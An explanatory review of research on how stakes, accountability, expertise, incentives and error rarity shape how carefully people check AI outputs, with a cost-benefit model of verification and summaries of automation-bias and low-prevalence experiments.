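# How deployment context changes the scrutiny people apply to AI outputs

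## What it means to check an AI's output, and how settings differ

Scrutiny of an AI system's output is the care a person takes to check whether it is right before using it. How closely people check depends partly on the person and partly on the deployment context, or setting: the task, the stakes, who has to answer for the result, how much time there is, and how the output appears on the screen. It is plausible, and commonly assumed, that professionals in high-stakes settings such as hospitals and law firms check more carefully than people asking a chatbot something at home, but there is less direct evidence for this than one might expect.

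In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of a chatbot's answer about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day. The wrong one gave 500 mg twice a day, in the same format and with the same closing advice to consult a healthcare professional. A hospital doctor who received the wrong version might know the usual range, could open a drug reference and would have to answer for the order, but might have a dozen other patients waiting. A person at home with a new prescription would have plenty of time and their own health at stake, but wouldn't know what a normal dose is. They might catch the error if they thought to compare the answer with the label on the pill bottle.

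Warren and colleagues tested only the public. Each of their 5,151 American participants saw a screenshot of one answer, right or wrong, about labetalol, a physics problem or the care of a houseplant. Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 on average on a five-point scale of accuracy, and the wrong ones 3.63. The difference is statistically significant but very small, so most people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

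### Skepticism, verification and reliance

"Noticing" an error can mean several things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use chatbots and similar tools to get something done, and separates skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the output against another source or one's own work, though a person can do this and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the output affect a decision, whether or not anyone checked it.

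Researchers often measure only reliance. All 18 studies in the review's summary table examined it, while six examined verification and two skepticism. Researchers who see only the final decision can't tell whether a person who avoided an error had doubts, looked the answer up, or just happened to prefer a different answer.

The distinction matters because each can occur or change without the others. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in all, using a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics. Some participants first read a short passage on why AI systems produce biased or false text. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning.

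People can verify AI outputs out of habit, whether or not an answer seems wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to log the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they opened a website, so checking depended on the person rather than on the chatbot's accuracy. The number of websites they visited did not predict a correct final answer, although visits to other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues had picked questions on which online sources conflict, which probably made the websites less useful than usual. But *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a smaller study of search and chat, similarly reports a correlation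 of only 0.03 between using a verification tactic and answering correctly across 88 sessions.

In the simplest case, people rely on an AI's output without checking it, which is harmless when the output is right. About 13% of the participants in *The Decision to Verify* sent the chatbot no message and opened no other page during the session, so they did not check anything they took from its answers.

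People can also check an AI's output less without agreeing with it more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer hard medical questions with an AI's help. One version of the display showed an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. People who saw it did fewer outside checks, by web search or by opening the links supplied, but did not agree with the AI more often. Measuring only agreement would have missed this drop in checking.

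### Automation bias and the errors it produces

People can rely on an AI too much, by following it when it is wrong (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Psychologists studied overreliance in aviation long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. Automation bias is using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

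Relying too heavily on an automated aid leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the aid when other evidence contradicts it, as when a doctor orders 500 mg of labetalol because the software recommends it, though a drug reference on the next screen gives 100 mg. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert. Omission errors are easy to forget in discussions of chatbots, because the user has no false statement to doubt.

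Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid was not fully reliable and that the gauges and map were always right.

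The aid gave no alert for six events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for people without it, who had to watch the instruments. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that contradicted the instrument readings. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

Participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it, so blind faith does not explain their reliance. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds, though this correlation does not show which came first.

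People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for people without it. An overall score would therefore have hidden the new errors. The participants were students earning course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk. The experiment shows that people can rely on an aid instead of looking for themselves, but not how far a pilot's own interest in landing safely would counteract that.

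In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka told some participants that they must verify the aid's instructions and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that others saw. Neither step reduced commission errors, and neither did working with a partner. Teaching people specifically about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but none of these measures reduced omission errors.

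The same pattern appeared in a medical task. Lyell and colleagues had 120 students in the last two years of medical school prescribe for fictional patients, and told them to double-check the software's alerts against a built-in drug reference. Without alerts, the students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions planted in the cases. They missed 8% when the alerts were correct and 78% when the software failed to flag the danger. False alerts led them to withhold a safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. The subject was serious, and the students had relevant training and could check the alerts on screen, although no real patient was at risk.

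Opening the reference might not have helped them. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the aid's bad advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". This effect is the reason to distinguish the checking rate (the share of outputs that users check) from the detection rate (the chance that a check finds an existing error).

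### The features of a setting

Words like "clinical" and "consumer" each cover several features, some of which may raise scrutiny while others lower it. Stakes are what is lost if an error stands. Who bears the loss also matters, since a doctor's mistake harms the patient, while home users bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision, or how one reached it, to others. The person who reads the output is not always the one held accountable. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI invented, but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada, not the customer, responsible for an error by the airline's chatbot.

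Expertise gives a reader some idea of what a normal answer looks like, and time allows them to act on a doubt. The difficulty of checking also varies more than people tend to assume. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives coding assistants as a case in which compiling or running the output reveals whether it is correct. At the other extreme, *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes places where patchy connections, expensive mobile data and a shortage of local reference sources make any check slow. The same chatbot's answer to the same health question can therefore be much harder for one person to check than for another, which affects whether a check is worth making.

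How often errors appear also affects how closely people check for them. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly, so clinicians may grow less vigilant as their tools improve. Chatbot users do notice errors, though. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular users, 81% recalled at least one false answer in the previous 30 days, a figure that excludes errors they missed.

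The last feature is whether the user requested the output. Someone who has just typed a question can compare the answer with what they asked. When an alert interrupts other work, the user has no such question in mind, and when an alert fails to appear, as in the omission errors, nothing prompts the user to check. When researchers ask users what makes them check, they name only some of these features. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) named stakes, perceived risk, past experience and knowledge of the subject.

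Typical cases of four settings compare roughly as follows, though real clinics and offices vary a good deal.

| Feature | Clinic | Consumer assistant | Law office | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes, and who bears them | Health; the patient | Health, money or plans; the user | The case; the client, and the lawyer's standing | Faulty software; the team and its users |
| Accountability | Clinician and hospital | Usually no one asks the user to justify anything | Lawyer who signs the filing | Programmer and code reviewers |
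| Expertise | High within the specialty | Often low | High in law, mixed on AI | Usually high |
| Time | Short | Up to the user | Depends on deadlines | Depends on deadlines |
| Cost of checking | Low for a dose, high for a diagnosis | A search, plus judging the sources | Low for a citation, higher for an argument | Low if running the code exposes the fault, high for hidden flaws |
| How often errors appear | Seldom, with an accurate tool | Now and then | Only when someone looks up the source | Often, through failed runs |
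| Output requested? | Often not: alerts and flags | Usually | Usually | Both: suggestions while typing, and answers to requests |

In a clinic, the stakes, accountability and expertise all favour close checking, but limited time, rare errors and unrequested alerts work against it. AHRQ describes the clinician as "the final filter" for AI output and adds that people do not always review such output effectively or consistently. A programmer with much less at stake may catch more errors than a clinician because errors can make a program crash.

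### Whether the subject matter itself prompts checking

If people do check more in high-stakes areas, something has to prompt them. Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to skepticism. Output-based skepticism starts when a response looks implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with something the reader knows. Category-based skepticism starts from the kind of content, because the reader knows that doses, policy terms or citations are error-prone or that errors in them can have serious consequences. A fluent answer with a wrong labetalol dose gives a lay reader almost no reason for output-based skepticism, so that reader's protection depends on recognizing that a dose is something to look up.

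The main gap in the evidence is whether people actually think that way. Researchers have more often assumed than shown that people take greater care in high-stakes areas, and the review found no study that varied the content category within one design. Experiments on medical questions generally use only medical questions, so if participants check a lot, the reason may be the subject, the difficulty of the questions, or the sort of people who signed up. *Alignment Debt* observes that research on verification has concentrated on areas such as clinical decisions and legal advice and paid less attention to routine use, so the low-stakes side of the comparison is often missing.

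The labetalol experiment, published in October 2026, a few months after the review, does vary the topic. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the physics or houseplant ones, as is commonly assumed, but the effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation between medicine and gardening. Among participants who saw a confidence cue beside the answer, the topic made no significant difference to how well they told right answers from wrong ones, because they were slightly warier of both the correct dose and the wrong one.

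Such wariness protects someone only if it leads to a check. Warren and colleagues could not observe whether it did, because participants rated a screenshot and had nothing to look up or decide. They also varied the topic but not who was reading. Comparing the hospital doctor with the person at home would change training, accountability and time pressure all at once, so even if the two differed greatly, we could not tell which of these was responsible.

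## When checking is worth the effort

The doctor and the person at home differ in several ways at once, but a simple cost-benefit model can take the differences one at a time. Suppose an AI's outputs are wrong with probability p, and an error that stands costs the user L. Someone who never checks expects to lose p × L per output. A check costs c, in time or money, and finds an existing error with probability d. Someone who checks therefore expects to lose c, plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors they miss. Checking is the cheaper course when

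p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. The three cases below use invented figures.

| Case | p | d | L | c | Loss a check prevents | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 5% | 0.8 | £2 | £0.50 | £0.08 | No |
| Drug dose, checked by a clinician | 2% | 0.8 | £5,000 | £5 | £80 | Yes |
| Lay person's health question | 5% | 0.1 | £1,000 | £20 | £5 | No |

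A check would cost the lay person £15 more than it saves on average, because they would find only one error in ten. This holds even though they have 500 times as much at stake as the cook and face a higher error rate than the clinician. Checking would become worthwhile if the stakes (L) rose above £4,000, the chance of finding an error (d) rose above 0.4, or the cost of a check (c) fell below £5. A clearly printed pill label can bring the cost down to about that level.

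The inequality leaves out the effort of correcting an error once someone has found it, as well as false alarms, in which a checker rejects a correct output. A single value of d is also a simplification, because people choose how hard to look. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), deeper checks take more effort. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest may mean redoing the work or asking an expert.

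*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the effort of checking, rather than the frequency of errors, limits the use of AI in regulated firms. When a tool copies fields out of documents, staff can compare each field with its source and still save time. In work that depends on judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as much effort as reaching one.

### When someone else bears the loss

L is the loss to the user, but most of the harm from a wrong dose falls on the patient. If the clinician bears only a share s of the loss, checking is worth it to them when p × d × s × L exceeds c. In the drug case, a clinician who felt 5% of the £5,000 loss would gain £4 from a check that costs £5, so they would skip it if they acted only on self-interest. The break-even share is 6.25%. Concern for the patient, professional pride and fear of a lawsuit all raise s. Accountability also raises it, by passing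 some of the patient's loss back to the person who can prevent it. Home users usually bear most of the loss themselves, so they may have a stronger personal reason to check than a professional does, though they may be less able to do it well.

An employer can also pay people to check, but the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at £1, d is 0.8, and the employer can reward only the errors that the reviewer catches. By the inequality, the reward per caught error must exceed £31.25 when 4% of outputs are wrong, and £1,250 when 0.1% are. Bastani and Cachon conclude that some firms might reasonably prefer a less reliable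 AI because it keeps people engaged.

A second checker also weakens the incentive to check. For example, if 4% of an AI's outputs contain an error that costs £50, and a £1 check catches 80% of errors, a lone reviewer saves £1.60 on average with each check, so the check is worth making. A reviewer who expects a colleague to catch 80% of the errors anyway saves only £0.32, less than the check costs. If both reviewers reason this way, neither checks and all the errors get through.

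Experiments with pairs have been discouraging, though they do not isolate this cause. Skitka's students did no better with a partner, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar failure when two people searched together for rare targets.

### How a more accurate AI can let more errors through

With the same figures (c £1, d 0.8 and L £50), checking pays only when the error rate p is above 2.5%. At 4%, users check everything and miss a fifth of the errors, so 0.8% of outputs contain an uncaught error. If a new version of the AI halves the error rate to 2%, users stop checking, and the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises to 2%. The AI's error rate must fall below 0.8% before fewer errors go uncaught than with the old version.

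The users themselves are better off, because their average cost per output, counting both checks and errors, drops from £1.40 to £1.00. The extra errors are a problem mainly when they also harm other people, or when users have misjudged how reliable the AI is.

In practice, users would not all stop checking at the same error rate. If they check a share q of outputs, uncaught errors make up p × (1 − q × d) of all outputs. When the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, more errors get through than before only if q falls below 75%. The paradox therefore requires a substantial drop in checking, but users don't have to stop completely.

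The jump in uncaught errors also depends on checking being all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets workers decide how long to check, and the chance that they have missed an error shrinks the longer they look. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an uncaught error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. As the error rate falls towards that threshold, a well-informed worker spends less time checking, so uncaught errors stay at about 0.85% of outputs instead of jumping. Improving the AI therefore makes the work faster, but it reduces uncaught errors only once the error rate is below the threshold.

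Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt gave the costs of a lookup and a missed error. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or every line in 96% of cases, which is closer to the all-or-nothing version. People may behave differently, especially since nobody gives them the costs in writing.

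*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort between doing each project well and taking on more projects. A better AI always raises total output if the worker judges the AI correctly, but it can lower output over some range if the worker overrates it, because the worker withdraws effort too quickly. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly.

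The two mistakes are unequal in Lijo's model as well. In the example above, suppose the true error rate is higher than about 8.5%. Workers who believe it is a tenth of its true value save about 12 minutes per task, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted. Those who believe the AI is ten times worse than it is lose only about seven minutes.

### Attention when errors are rare

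So far d has stayed fixed while p changed. But research on monitoring suggests that people also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) describes a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that such complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do on most hospital wards.

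Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity most precisely in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag X-ray. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe looked for the same effect in a working clinic (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

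The two sessions differed in more than how rare cancers were, since one took place during ordinary clinical work. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' scans, than in the laboratory, where they knew they were in a study. But the higher apparent stakes in the clinic should have led them to miss fewer.

A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was very large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but effects were larger in smaller studies, so the true figure is probably lower. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

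The effect was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Few AI users get such immediate feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. A wrong sentence in a fluent answer is also a different kind of target from a tumour or a knife, so these experiments give a reason to expect detection rates to fall but don't show by how much.

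Even a moderate fall in d would matter, because a check that finds fewer errors is worth less. In the £50 example, if d dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 3.3%, instead of 2.5%.

### Misjudging the AI and the check

People decide whether to check based on their beliefs about p and d, but they have poor information about both. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds its model of reliance on the fact that users learn whether the AI was right only when they verify. An unchecked answer that seems to have worked counts in the AI's favour, even if it was wrong. People who start out trusting the AI therefore see little evidence that would correct them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) adds that optimistic messages about benchmark scores can lead users to check less, or not at all.

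Learning the true error rate takes more checking than most people would do. To be 95% confident that p is below the 2.5% threshold, someone would need to check 119 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. In Lijo's example, which has a lower threshold, they would need to check 352.

Underestimating the error rate can let many errors through. Lijo gave the AI reviewer drafts of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated the true rate, none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, 22.5% of them did. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole difference came from checking less.

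Misjudging d gives people false reassurance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits software by itself. They said they had checked the work and felt confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible failure because their generic checks could not have exposed them.

Well-written text may have a similar effect even without a check. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, argues that readers without expertise treat fluency as a sign of quality, so an answer that reads well feels as if someone has already evaluated it. Stein's essay is an opinion piece, but its argument is consistent with the small gap that Warren and colleagues found between ratings of right and wrong answers. Supporting material can also mislead. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in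 knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

### Rational neglect or bias?

If checking often costs more than it saves, people who skip it may be behaving sensibly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make this argument formally. Their user either accepts an AI's answer or works one out alone, which takes effort. Accepting is the better choice whenever

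AI's chance of being right ≥ user's own chance − effort cost ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a user who works out the answer alone would be right 80% of the time, the effort costs £1, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to £10. This user should accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, even if they know it is less accurate than they are. The gap between the user's accuracy and this threshold shrinks as the stakes grow, but it disappears only if the effort costs nothing. An experimenter who counted how often the user followed wrong answers would call this overreliance.

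To call too little checking a bias, a researcher needs to know how much checking would have been right. The definition of complacency in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires monitoring "below a normative rate". Counting how often people followed wrong advice does not establish that rate. Skitka's students, for instance, had little to lose by following the aid, but glancing at the gauges would also have taken very little effort.

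Studies that resemble real work have the same problem. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished sooner than consultants without it and were more often wrong. They may have trusted the model too much or cared too little about an experimental task to check the model's answers thoroughly, and the published data fit both explanations.

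If people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, changing either should change how much they rely on AI, and it generally does. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that online workers over-relied less when checking was easier or a correct answer earned more. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's advice. Those paid only for correct answers accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task themselves 50.5% of the time. A bonus for correct answers that people worked out alone cut this to 13.0%, and a bonus limited to images on which the AI was unsure cut it to 19.9%.

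Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer, so they were paying attention to the incentives. But accuracy hardly changed, going from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Both bonuses also made people reject the AI more often on images where it was better than they were. A response to incentives shows that effort is partly a choice, but not that people had chosen the right amount to begin with.

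Researchers could test this more directly by telling people the true values of p and d. If people then checked about as much as the inequality implies they should, their earlier neglect came from bad information. If they still skipped checks that were clearly worth the effort, bias would be the better explanation.

When people check an output and still miss an error, the miss is harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort. Asking for more evidence when targets are rare can be reasonable, and Evans and colleagues call the effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, though perhaps not in cancer screening. However, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, attributes most misses of rare targets to lost concentration, which is not a decision about evidence. In *Graded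 prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but target frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

People most likely have a good deal of control over whether they check and much less over how well they pay attention while checking. Either kind of neglect can cause harm, since a check that is not worth a clinician's time may still be well worth doing for the patient.

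### What the model predicts

Higher stakes should increase checking mainly among people who can recognise an error with reasonable effort. For lay users with a low d, an easier or more effective check should help more than a warning that the subject is serious. Accountability should matter most when an error would harm someone else, and it should work less well when each reviewer expects another to catch the error.

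As an AI improves, people will probably check its outputs less, so uncaught errors should fall more slowly than the AI's error rate and may sometimes rise. If people also become less attentive when errors are rare, those who do check should miss a larger share of the errors, whether they are professionals or novices. Telling people the real error rate should change how much they check only if they had misjudged it.

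The inequality does not imply that checking is generally more worthwhile in clinics than in homes. The value of checking could vary as much between tasks in one setting as it does between settings. For example, a clinician should check an AI's suggested dose more often than its suggested diagnosis, because she can verify the dose in a drug reference in seconds.

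## Laboratory experiments that raise the stakes or make people answerable

Laboratory experiments can test the cost-benefit model's prediction about stakes better than a comparison of clinics with homes, which differ in too many other ways. Researchers can give everyone the same task and the same AI, then randomly choose who stands to lose more from a mistake or who will have to explain their decisions afterwards. Most participants are students or online workers, and the stakes are usually a few cents or a few pounds.

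The results conflict. Higher stakes reduced overreliance in some experiments, made little difference in another and increased it in a third.

### Paying more for correct answers

Stanford HAI's report that pay and ease of checking both affect overreliance comes from a set of maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to find the right exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often at the higher rate.

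Half of these people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could check whether it ran through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.93 for the fifty-fold pay rise. In an exploratory experiment, a group of 15 people saw a route that turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them ever followed a wrong suggestion. Written directions ("left, left, up") worked no better than showing the AI's answer alone.

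Maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because anyone with some patience can trace a route and see whether it crosses a wall. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions that were much harder to check. These were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model that supplied the advice got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank.

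The five experiments had 3,132 participants in all. In the first two, no money depended on the answers. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. People who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the rates first without stakes and then with them.

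| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people): payment rule stated once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people): reminder at every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people): AI's answer shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

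When people had the AI, raising the stakes increased their accuracy by five to seven percentage points each time. It also made them decline more often in Studies 3 and 4, though not detectably in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this.

Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from consulting the AI less often. In Study 3, people facing stakes consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without stakes. But in Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, and accuracy still doubled, so some people must have rejected an answer they were shown. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether these people looked anything up, so the experiments show that stakes reduced reliance, but not that they increased verification.

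Even with money at risk, people with the AI did worse than people without it, and they would have done better to decline every question. Under this payment rule, declining loses nothing, and answering is worthwhile only for someone with more than an even chance of being right. The Study 3 averages imply that people with the AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

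They answered anyway because they thought they were right. In Study 2, when there were no stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. With stakes, confidence among people with the AI was almost the same, at 73.5. In the model's terms, the payment rule raised the loss from an error (L), but people still greatly underestimated the error rate (p).

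Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice this poor cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The AI was unreliable here, but participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Anyone used to a chatbot that usually gets facts right had some reason to believe this one. The experiments are weaker evidence of carelessness than of how little modest stakes do to correct a mistaken belief about an AI's reliability.

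### More time, but no better decisions

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, used a task that looks more like medicine. Participants examined "X-rays" of invented creatures built from blocks and decided whether each had a made-up bone disease, which meant finding at least two symptoms from a list. They diagnosed 40 creatures on their own, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right about 28 of them.

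One group read that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and that treatment was invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. Their bonus was £4.50, but it would start to shrink below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

When they had the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each diagnosis. They were no more accurate, and they followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often, a small-to-medium effect (r = 0.27). Johnson had predicted higher accuracy and less overreliance.

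The extra time seems to have done the raised-stakes group little good. Johnson looked at cases in which a participant's own first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that participants kept their correct diagnosis. In the raised-stakes group, extra time apparently neither helped nor harmed, since the odds ratio for time (3.09) is multiplied by 0.32 under raised stakes, which gives almost exactly one. Johnson, however, describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, and suggests that people who were unsure of their own diagnosis may have let the AI take some of the responsibility when more was at stake.

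This study was small, with 24 people in one group and 28 in the other after exclusions, and the groups differed significantly on only one performance measure, overreliance. When the AI contradicted a correct first diagnosis, the median participant kept that diagnosis 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.054). The story about the disease may not have changed how much people cared, since the median rating of the task's importance was five out of five in both groups. The increase in overreliance could easily fail to replicate. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from raising the stakes, though there was no sign of one.

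Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found something similar in a larger experiment. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants judged each of 24 reviews alone, saw the AI's verdict, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right half the time, and participants did not learn whether their own answers were right.

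Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer. The second also took away 80 cents for a wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds. The experiment therefore compares higher stakes with lower stakes rather than with no stakes.

The 80-cent penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they stuck to their answer slightly less often under the penalty. The rate dropped by 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The payment rule did not significantly predict this rate in the regression analysis, so these drops may be due to chance.

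The penalty worked better when the software instead explained its verdict by highlighting the words behind it. People then accepted correct advice more often than they did under the basic rule, without becoming more likely to accept wrong advice. But they accepted correct advice no more often than people who saw no explanation and faced no penalty. The ChatGPT explanations were of little use as evidence because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict on the same review.

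In both experiments, people put in more effort with almost no benefit. Time spent on a decision is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny. Someone may use an extra ten seconds to test the AI's answer, or may just hesitate before accepting it.

### Incentives combined with feedback

The largest improvement came from an experiment that offered more than money. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when its answer was wrong.

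Study 3 had 450 participants. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with incentives and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed it more often when it was right, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%.

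People thus became better at telling good advice from bad, instead of just trusting the chatbot less. In Holstein and colleagues' image task, by contrast, bonuses only made people reject more advice, including advice better than their own judgement.

Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Money should give people more reason to avoid errors, while feedback should reveal errors they would otherwise never notice and so give them a better idea of how often the chatbot is wrong. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments had money at stake but no feedback, and their accuracy with the AI rose by at most seven points. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, which provided both, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the larger gain is what one would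 expect if feedback caused much of the improvement.

Feedback may also have taught people about the puzzles. On the one puzzle each participant solved without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with incentives and feedback and 42.4% without, a larger gap than on the puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong advice. Someone who learns that their first answers are often wrong will slow down whether or not an AI is involved. So at least some of the improvement probably came from better puzzle-solving, which made the chatbot's mistakes easier to spot.

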